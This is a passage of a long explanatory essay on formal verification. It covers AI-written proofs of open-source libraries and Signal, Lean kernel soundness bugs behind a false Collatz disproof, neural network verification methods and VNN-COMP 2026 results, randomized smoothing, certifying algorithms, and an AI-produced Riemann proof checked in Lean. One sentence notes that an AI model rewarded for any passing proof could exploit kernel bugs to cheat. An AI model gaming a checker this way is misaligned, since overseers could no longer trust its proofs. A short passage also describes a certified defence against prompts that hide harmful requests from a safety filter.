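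Anthropic and Theorem then applied a similar idea to software in daily use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them are included in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash. Each fuzz test contains a small entry point that passes an input to the library. The researchers turned these tests into specifications by requiring the program to behave well on every input, not just the ones tried.

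EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems stating that when the program starts at one of 239 entry points with any input under 64 MB, it exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The theorems are about RISC-V machine code running in a model of Linux.

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. People would probably have written much shorter proofs, but they could not have written them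 for 123 libraries.

A proof attempt can't succeed while a crash is possible, so the attempts also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A buffer overflow writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, and attackers can often use one to take control of a program.

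"No crash" is only a partial specification, and two further experiments used stronger ones. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format, which is a stronger result than the round trip it had proved for zlib in Lean. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. To check that description against real Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the programs on which they differed, up to about 850, were all known edge cases. As with the Lean version of zlib, only tests connect the proof to the standard program that people use every day.

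The 239 theorems don't cover code that no fuzz test calls, or problems caused by several threads running at once, libraries loaded at startup, or faulty hardware. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The study used RISC-V and musl, a simpler C library.

That difference greatly affects the amount of work. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) compares two versions of the function that tests whether two strings are equal. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions with 4 jumps, while the version that glibc selects for a recent x86 processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. glibc calls this function before the user's program begins. The security firms Zellic and V12 nevertheless proved a theorem about complete runs of an x86 program with glibc, about six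 weeks after they started building their framework. The theorem assumes one particular processor, a single thread, and a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, but every run that gets past start-up must end as specified.

Google DeepMind reported a result for ARM in November. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messenger, including that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Their theorems connect the unmodified machine code to the kinds of games and reductions that cryptographers use on paper. Unlike seL4's developers, the programmers of Signal and the 123 libraries didn't have to write their code with a proof in mind.

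### Does it compile, and where?

Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, so readers have to judge them by checking a few other things. Buzzard's post on the Xena blog lists questions to ask about a Lean project, especially one written by AI. A reader has to ask whether the theorem states what its author meant, and then find out whether the code compiles.

Checking a proof independently can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because unknown code could in principle delete his files, and he soon ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory and the code compiled on it. A court or regulator that wanted to check such a proof independently would need its own machine.

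Isolation protects the result of the check as well as the files. Lean runs some of a project's code while compiling it, and malicious code can interfere with the kernel if both run in the same process. A careful reviewer therefore exports the finished proof to a file and has a separate process check it. Comparator, the Lean tool that matches a proof against the reviewer's own statement of the theorem, does this.

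### What does it take for granted?

A list of axioms doesn't reveal assumptions in the definitions or hypotheses. The Ethereum Foundation audited Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The announcement of the proofs had disclosed standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel and of a translated description of RISC-V. It also listed less common ones, including that memory behaves consistently and that the mechanism joining separately proved components works. A mistake in that mechanism could make the whole system wrong even if every component is right. The audit went through the code from the bottom up and catalogued what it assumes and proves.

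### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Kleppmann argued in 2025 that getting an invalid proof past a checker is virtually impossible, because the checker is small and itself verified. However, Lean's main kernel is a C++ program, and the verification project *Lean4Lean* (2024) concerns a separate checker. Still, *Lean4Lean* notes that in the history of Lean 3, nobody reported a soundness bug, meaning one that lets the kernel accept a false theorem.

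On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help and no skipped steps. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour of that report, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

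The bug was in how the kernel handled certain data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. If such a type had a parameter that its definition never used, the kernel failed to type-check part of it and could accept an ill-formed proof. Lean (2026) explains that comparator gave no protection because the flaw was in the finished proof and remained after export. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

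A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), only a malicious program running inside the same process could exploit it, so anyone using comparator was safe. A later release fixed further soundness bugs. For one of them, nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof, although Lean's developers believe that the kernel from the *Lean4Lean* project would have rejected it. Lean 3's clean record may be partly due to how few people were looking for bugs.

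Lean's developers describe the Collatz bug as something that a malicious program can use, and an honest proof is unlikely to need an ill-formed type of this kind. Anyone can check an old proof by running it through the corrected kernel, and if it passes, that bug did not affect it. Maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, rebuild it for new versions of Lean, which rechecks its proofs. Projects that stay on an old version get no such recheck, so a reviewer should ask which version of the kernel accepted the proof.

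A second kernel helps most against honest mistakes, since an accidental error would have to run into a bug in both. Someone who wants to cheat, or an AI model rewarded in training for any proof that passes, just needs two bugs instead of one, and Kumar had two. Each additional kernel makes cheating harder. The Lean project now hosts several independent kernels and invites people to submit more, because a disagreement between them exposes a bug.

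*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Lawrence Paulson's blog, Machine Logic, discusses how much a proof assistant's kernel should contain. Isabelle, which Paulson created, builds its recursive data types outside the kernel, from simpler rules that the kernel checks. A mistake in that construction should make a proof fail, whereas the same mistake inside Lean's kernel produced a false theorem. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, so a smaller kernel lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

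These bugs justify rechecking proofs, but they are a poor reason to go back to unchecked ones. Of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, the company has retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

### How much is left to trust?

The size of the trusted base depends on where the proof stops. A verified compiler such as CompCert removes the compiler from the base. A proof about machine code also removes the compiler, but adds a model of the processor. Leip argues that this is a good trade because a processor model is simpler than a model of a programming language and can be reused for every program. The proofs about Signal are about 6.5 million lines long and rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. A reviewer therefore reads one line for every 250 that the kernel checks, though 26,000 lines is still as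 long as several books.

The kernel is also only part of the software that runs when a proof assistant reports that a proof is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The bug was outside the kernel, in a basic function that cuts pieces out of strings, and it affected every stable version up to that one.

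A verified program written in Lean also runs on Lean's runtime, C++ code that manages memory and other basic operations. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in that runtime. The fuzzing also found a way to make the program fail that no specification had ruled out. Neither bug contradicted a theorem, but both still matter for security. Once a program has a proof, testers will usually find more bugs by testing the unproved code underneath it than by retesting the proved part.

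## Proving properties of a trained neural network

The code that runs a neural network is much simpler than a kernel or a compression library. For each layer, it multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Programmers could prove this code correct with the methods they use for other programs, but the proof would hold for any weights, including random ones. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which a training algorithm adjusted to fit examples, and nobody specified what any individual weight should do.

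Usually nobody can specify the behavior as a whole either. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if people could formalize what makes the answers correct, they probably wouldn't need a network. Researchers therefore prove partial specifications, nearly always in this form:

> For every input x in a region X, the output f(x) satisfies a condition.

For local robustness, the region contains every picture that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel value, and the condition is that the label stays the same. Like Dafny's solver, a network verifier searches for a counterexample, which here is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. It proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists.

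### A network with two hidden neurons

Take a network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
> h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)  
> y = h₁ + h₂

We want to prove that y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is never more than 1, but a verifier can use only the weights.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges from layer to layer. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h₂, so y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too weak, because it includes the case where h₁ and h₂ are both 1, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

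We can do better by splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

> If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.  
> If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, so y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 and the property holds. The split works only because we kept the fact that the input to one neuron is minus the input to the other. If we fixed the sign of x₁ − x₂ but still let x₂ − x₁ range from −1 to 1, we would get an upper bound of 2 again.

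Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a method called CROWN that preserves such relations by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If the input z to a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

> ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1 without any split.

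Linear bounds aren't always enough. The function that returns the larger of two numbers is also a small network, m = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose we want to prove that m ≤ 1.2 for inputs between 0 and 1. Intervals give m ≤ 2. Linear bounds give m ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. If we split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, m is x₁ in one case and x₂ in the other, so m ≤ 1.

### Branch and bound

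The best verifiers use both ideas, in a procedure called branch and bound. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, it works like this:

1. Compute bounds for the whole region. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, and create one subproblem for each sign.
3. Treat each subproblem the same way. The property holds if it holds in all of them.

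Once every neuron in a subproblem has a fixed sign, the network is linear there, and the verifier can determine exactly whether a counterexample exists. Branch and bound is therefore complete, meaning it settles every query given enough time. Interval and linear bounds alone are incomplete because they may return "unknown". Both kinds of method should be sound, which means they never report a proof of a false property.

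The number of cases can double with every split, so 300 neurons could mean 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Good bounds usually settle most branches early, and much current research is on reducing the work further. Ren and colleagues cut average running time by 17% to 30% by skipping subproblems that are probably still too coarse to settle. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) bound several neurons jointly, but only where a heuristic suggests that it will help. Their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than the original.

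No known method is fast on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof disguises a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle is to make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the clause becomes

> 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

This equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. A second expression, x − ReLU(2x − 1), is zero only when x is 0 or 1, which excludes values in between. The query is then whether some input makes all the clauses 1 and all the second expressions 0. A verifier that answered every such query quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

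### VNN-COMP 2026

An annual competition measures what the tools can do in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verifiers from 11 teams. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tools ran on rented machines of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

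The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 94% of the instances in the main track. The table shows its results for the whole track and for a few of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
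| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole main track | | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

A second track had 245 instances, and α,β-CROWN solved them all.

The 94% depends on the choice of benchmarks, so it does not predict the success rate on other networks. Almost a third of the instances concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and the winning team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. On the other hand, the designers of several benchmarks deliberately removed easy instances. Of 60 queries about image classifiers, 36 were chosen because they had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out in earlier runs. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

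How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGGNet-16 has well over a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its queries change only a single pixel, so few neurons can switch sign. Transformers also contain multiplications and exponentials that straight lines fit poorly. The way a function is written matters too, and one benchmark uses a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, much as the seL4 team wrote C that was easy to reason about.

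Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made with Claude Code in two months, came second. It solved 3,108 instances without a penalty. SuperSimple, a baseline that never splits, proved 544 properties, about a quarter of the winner's total, though it ran without a graphics processor.

### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers marked as incorrect, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 answers marked as incorrect, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances but scored −3,270 points because of 86 penalties.

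A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can test by running the network. The organizers accept a proof unless some other tool produces a valid counterexample. They credited ACT with proving all 200 vision transformer properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. Any false proofs among the 200 would probably have gone unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the instances for which they could find a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it also received ten penalties elsewhere. SobolBox draws its conclusions from samples of the network's output. Its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", yet the organizers counted 204 of them as proofs.

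Some benchmarks guard against this because their designers know the right answers. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, and four tools solved them all. Another contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss.

A proof assistant checks its finished proof with a small kernel, but neural network verifiers generally produce no proof that another program could check. Anyone relying on the result therefore has to trust the whole verifier. The organizers hope eventually to require checkable proofs. Until then, someone who needs a reliable answer can run several verifiers that share little code.

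### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft used in the competition, comes with something close to a complete safety specification. Engineers had computed a table of the best maneuver in each situation, but it took up too much memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

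The inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, and the table already listed the advice for each of its points. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and built a verifier, Reluplex, to check them. One property is that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The ten properties don't cover every encounter, so even this specification is partial.

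Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled every query within a 116-second limit, often in a few seconds. The property held in 139 queries and failed in 47. Many of the violations concern a milder rule, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Breaking that rule doesn't by itself put two aircraft on a collision course, but each counterexample gives engineers a specific encounter to examine.

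### Real numbers and machine numbers

Most network verifiers model the network using real-number arithmetic, but the network usually runs on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about seven significant digits. As a result, the order of operations affects the answer. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

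*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign always rises with x in real arithmetic, but it can fall slightly in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A lender could therefore have a valid proof that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score in the mathematical model, while the program that computes the score sometimes does lower it.

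The discrepancy also caused trouble in VNN-COMP. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it. In 2026, the organizers reran each counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the input met its limits exactly but the output missed by up to 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result didn't count against a rival's proof, so two tools could still earn full marks for opposite answers.

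Verifying the actual program would close the gap, but general software verifiers perform poorly on neural networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them, using their settings from a 2024 competition, on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% and the wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools have since improved, though unevenly.

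An engineer can also leave a margin for rounding error. If a verifier proves y ≤ 1.4 in real arithmetic, and a separate analysis shows that rounding can't change the result by more than 0.1, then y ≤ 1.5 holds on the machine. The analysis has to cover the order of operations, which may differ between processors. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

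Developers often round the weights as well, to save memory. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) treats each weight as an interval. With errors the size of 8-bit rounding in one layer of a digit classifier, it proved that 69 of 100 pictures would keep a safe classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The proof covers the rounded weights but not the integer arithmetic that such a network may use.

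### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without any analysis of the weights. Instead of asking the network for one label, it adds random noise to the picture many times and returns the label that comes up most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard formula in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, p_A the probability of the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the picture of length less than

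> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed label. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If we know only p_A, we can use 1 − p_A for p_B, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

To see why, suppose a flat boundary at distance d from the picture separates the label "stop sign" from everything else. The noisy picture stays on the "stop sign" side with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), so d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). An attacker has to move the picture by at least d before "stop sign" loses its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so an attacker has to move the picture at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) for a boundary of any shape.

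Nobody can compute p_A exactly, but a tester can estimate it. Suppose the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "stop sign". As with a thousand random tests of an ordinary function, the tester can then say with 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.997. The random sample is easier to justify here because the tester chose the noise. With σ = 0.25, for pixel values from 0 to 1, R is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69.

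That is the total for the whole picture. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 color picture, it allows a change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255 in each value. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values that VGGNet-16 takes, it allows less than half a level.

The time needed to compute a certificate depends only on how long the network takes to run, so the method works on networks that verifiers can't analyze. In 2019 it certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures as correctly labeled under any change of length up to 0.5. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, though, so anyone who deploys it must run the network many times for each picture and accept less accurate labels. A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because the sample was misleading, at most 5% in the example above.

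Tumlin and colleagues also offer certificates by conformal inference, which uses sampled inputs to predict a range for the output on another random input. It works for any kind of network. But it only bounds how often the output falls outside that range, so it gives little protection against someone searching for an input that makes this happen. Randomized smoothing covers every change within the radius, including the one an attacker would choose.

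### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters. Leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their language models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, some 7,000 times as many.

Verifiers can't yet handle the whole of even the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) analyzes it one layer at a time. Researchers often study a layer by training a simpler stand-in whose neurons, called features, people can label. Ladner and Althoff drew a region around the values that a sentence and its paraphrases produced at a layer, and proved a limit on how far the stand-in's output could differ from the original's within that region. Nobody has proved that every paraphrase falls inside the region,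 because a verifier would have to follow the sentence through all the earlier layers. When they retrained one stand-in to make it easier to verify, the proven limit on its error fell by about 90%. But the verifier could guarantee that a feature would stay among the 20 most active for only two or three of the original 20.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for attention, the part of the network that relates words to each other, in single layers of GPT-2. For one type of query and a small perturbation, its new method certified 85.4%, compared with 8.5% for intervals and 0.2% for CROWN, which uses linear bounds. Linear bounds can therefore certify less than intervals, although they did better in most of the smaller examples.

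Memory is another obstacle, because a verifier has to store much more than the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed nearly 27 gigabytes to verify a network whose weights take up about 4. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory on each, but required their method to use intervals for some neurons. For a deeper network, the resulting bounds were still sound but off by as much as 792, which made them useless. Another way of dividing the work kept the bounds identical but cut peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

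According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), guarantees at the scale of current language models apply to wrappers, distributions, tests or recorded behavior, not to the worst case of the network itself. One such wrapper, Erase-and-Check, deletes words from a prompt in various combinations and runs a safety filter on each result. If the filter catches a harmful request, an attacker can't hide it by adding a few words, because one of the combinations removes exactly those words. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes existing work on language models as mostly probing and testing, and proposes a statistical test of whether two models produce the same distribution of text.

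### Why a robust network can still be wrong

Even with a better verifier, proving local robustness would not prove correctness, because a network that labels every picture "pedestrian" is also robust. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's definition also requires the correct label, but it applies only to pictures that somebody has labeled. A proof about one photograph of a stop sign will almost never cover a new photograph of the same sign, because the two would have to be within two brightness levels of each other at every pixel.

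The regions are often very small. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the property is that a classifier keeps its label when a camera moves by a distance on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter. α,β-CROWN proved this for 93 of the 100 instances.

Training a network to be provably robust over larger regions lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255, labeled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% were both correctly labeled and robust. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 levels, which people barely notice, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

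With language, it isn't clear which changes to the input should leave the output unchanged. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction for 21% of the paraphrases. Some of those changed predictions are probably errors, but others may be reasonable, since a synonym can shift a sentence's meaning or style. No one has specified which are which. When people can define an acceptable answer for a task, it may be easier to check each answer than to verify the network that produced it.

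## Checking each output instead of the system

A user can check some answers without knowing anything about the system that produced them. If someone asks a language model for two factors of 77 and gets 7 and 11, one multiplication shows that the answer is right, so they don't need a proof about the model's weights.

Checking an answer usually requires the system to return something extra. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each output, and a much simpler program, called a checker, can use it to confirm that this particular output is right. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues say they know of more than 100 such algorithms and argue that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks.

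### Two rooms and five guests

Suppose an organizer wants to divide guests between a red room and a green room so that no two rivals share a room. We can draw this as a graph, with a point for each guest and a line between each pair of rivals. If such a division exists, the graph is called bipartite, and the division is called a two-coloring. An ordinary program answers only "yes" or "no", and the organizer has to trust the answer. A certifying program also provides the division when the answer is "yes", and an odd cycle when the answer is "no". An odd cycle is a closed chain of rivals with an odd number of links.

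Say there are five guests, and the rivalries are A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E and D–E. The method that McConnell and colleagues describe works like this:

1. Put A in the red room, and A's rivals B and C in the green room.
2. Put each placed guest's unplaced rivals in the other room, and record who sent them there. B sends D to the red room, and C sends E there.
3. Look for rivals in the same room. D and E are both in the red room, so trace each of them back to A. The two paths and the line D–E form the chain A–B–D–E–C–A, which has five links.

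The checker confirms that all five links are on the list of rivalries, that the chain closes, and that five is odd. Rooms have to alternate along the chain, so after five steps A would need to be in both rooms. If D and E make peace, the program returns A, D and E in one room and B and C in the other, and the checker confirms that each of the four remaining rivalries is between rivals in different rooms.

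The organizer can rely on either answer without knowing how the program found it or knowing the theorem that every graph without a two-coloring contains an odd cycle. The programmer does need that theorem, because it guarantees that the program will always have a certificate to return.

If x is the input, y the output and w the certificate, only one statement about the software needs a proof:

> If the checker accepts (x, y, w), then y is an acceptable output for x.

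This statement includes no assumptions about the solver, so it holds whether the solver is a buggy program, a trained network or a hostile contractor. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) develops a method for proving such checkers correct.

Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher came to this approach through a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. LEDA's test of whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines had been in heavy use for two years before anyone noticed it was faulty. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) reports that the developers began rebuilding the library around certificates in about 1995. The new test returns either a description of a drawing without crossings or a part of the graph that makes one impossible. A wrong answer now goes unnoticed only if the checker also fails to reject the certificate. Developers can also test the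 program on any input, including those for which nobody knows the right answer.

For some questions, only one of the two answers is easy to certify. With three rooms instead of two, a valid division still proves that the answer is "yes", but nobody knows a kind of certificate for "no" that is always short.

### Code that arrives with a proof

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied a similar idea to programs from untrusted suppliers. An operating system kernel publishes a safety policy, and a supplier sends machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel checks the proof once and can then run the code repeatedly at full speed.

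*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) works through an example in which the supplier sends a hand-optimized function that adds up the numbers in a list. Both sides compute the same formula from the code and the policy. The supplier proves the formula, and the receiver checks the proof against its own copy, so the supplier can't substitute an easier formula. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the proof will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered code is also safe. A digital signature would show only who sent the code, which could still be unsafe because even trusted people make mistakes.

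Under this policy, the function is "safe" if it reads only permitted memory and returns an integer whenever it finishes, so a version that returned 0 for every list would pass.

### AI models that prove their own code

Suppliers had to write these proofs themselves or build tools to write them, but AI models can now write both the code and the proof. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) measures how well three AI agents do this on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. The agent writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the reference. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In CLEVER's original evaluation, the best systems completed all four steps for 1 of the 161 problems. Claude Opus 4.6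 completed them for 59, but the original systems were older, used other tools and had a ten-minute limit.

Many of the remaining failures came from the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found flaws in 80 of the reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. Fifteen references used "and" where they needed "if … then". This mistake would turn "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest item" into "the list isn't empty, and the result is its largest item". No program can meet that requirement when the list is empty. Other flawed references were too weak, so a program could still meet them.

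| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs proved to meet the reference (of 161) | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| – where the reference was sound (of 78 feasible problems) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| – where the reference was flawed | 34 | 33 | 24 |
| Programs proved to meet the agent's own specification, which also matched the English (of 157 feasible problems) | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

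So about a third of the programs that passed against a reference had a valid proof that they met a flawed specification. The last row avoids the flawed references, but it depends on the agents' own judgment that their specifications matched the English. Lean can't check that judgment, and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work.

Larger programs are harder for AI agents. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with 2,705 fixed specifications and asked for both the code and the proofs. With 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. A missing proof may mean that the code is wrong.

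### A proof that nobody has read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

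They didn't have to follow the argument to do this. The statement is one line of Lean and was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the exported proof is 62 gigabytes. A checker called con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Con-leche has its own proof of correctness. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building the checker after AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers.

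On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft, but Torres reports that readers using AI models alerted Vakil to problems in about eight hours. People could rely on Claude's proof before anyone could explain it, but they could not yet rely on Masullo's, even though it was written for people to read.

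This is the clearest case of trust without explanation, because the checker establishes whether to believe the answer, which an explanation would otherwise help people judge. It also doesn't matter who or what found the proof. Cryptographers can prove that a particular model produced an output, but that doesn't show that the output is right. Mathematicians still want an explanation of the Riemann proof because they hope to use its ideas elsewhere.

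Some certificates are also explanations, though nobody can use 17 million lines of Lean as one. The odd cycle shows the organizer which five guests make the division impossible, and persuading any two neighbors in the cycle to make peace would break it.

### When an answer can be checked

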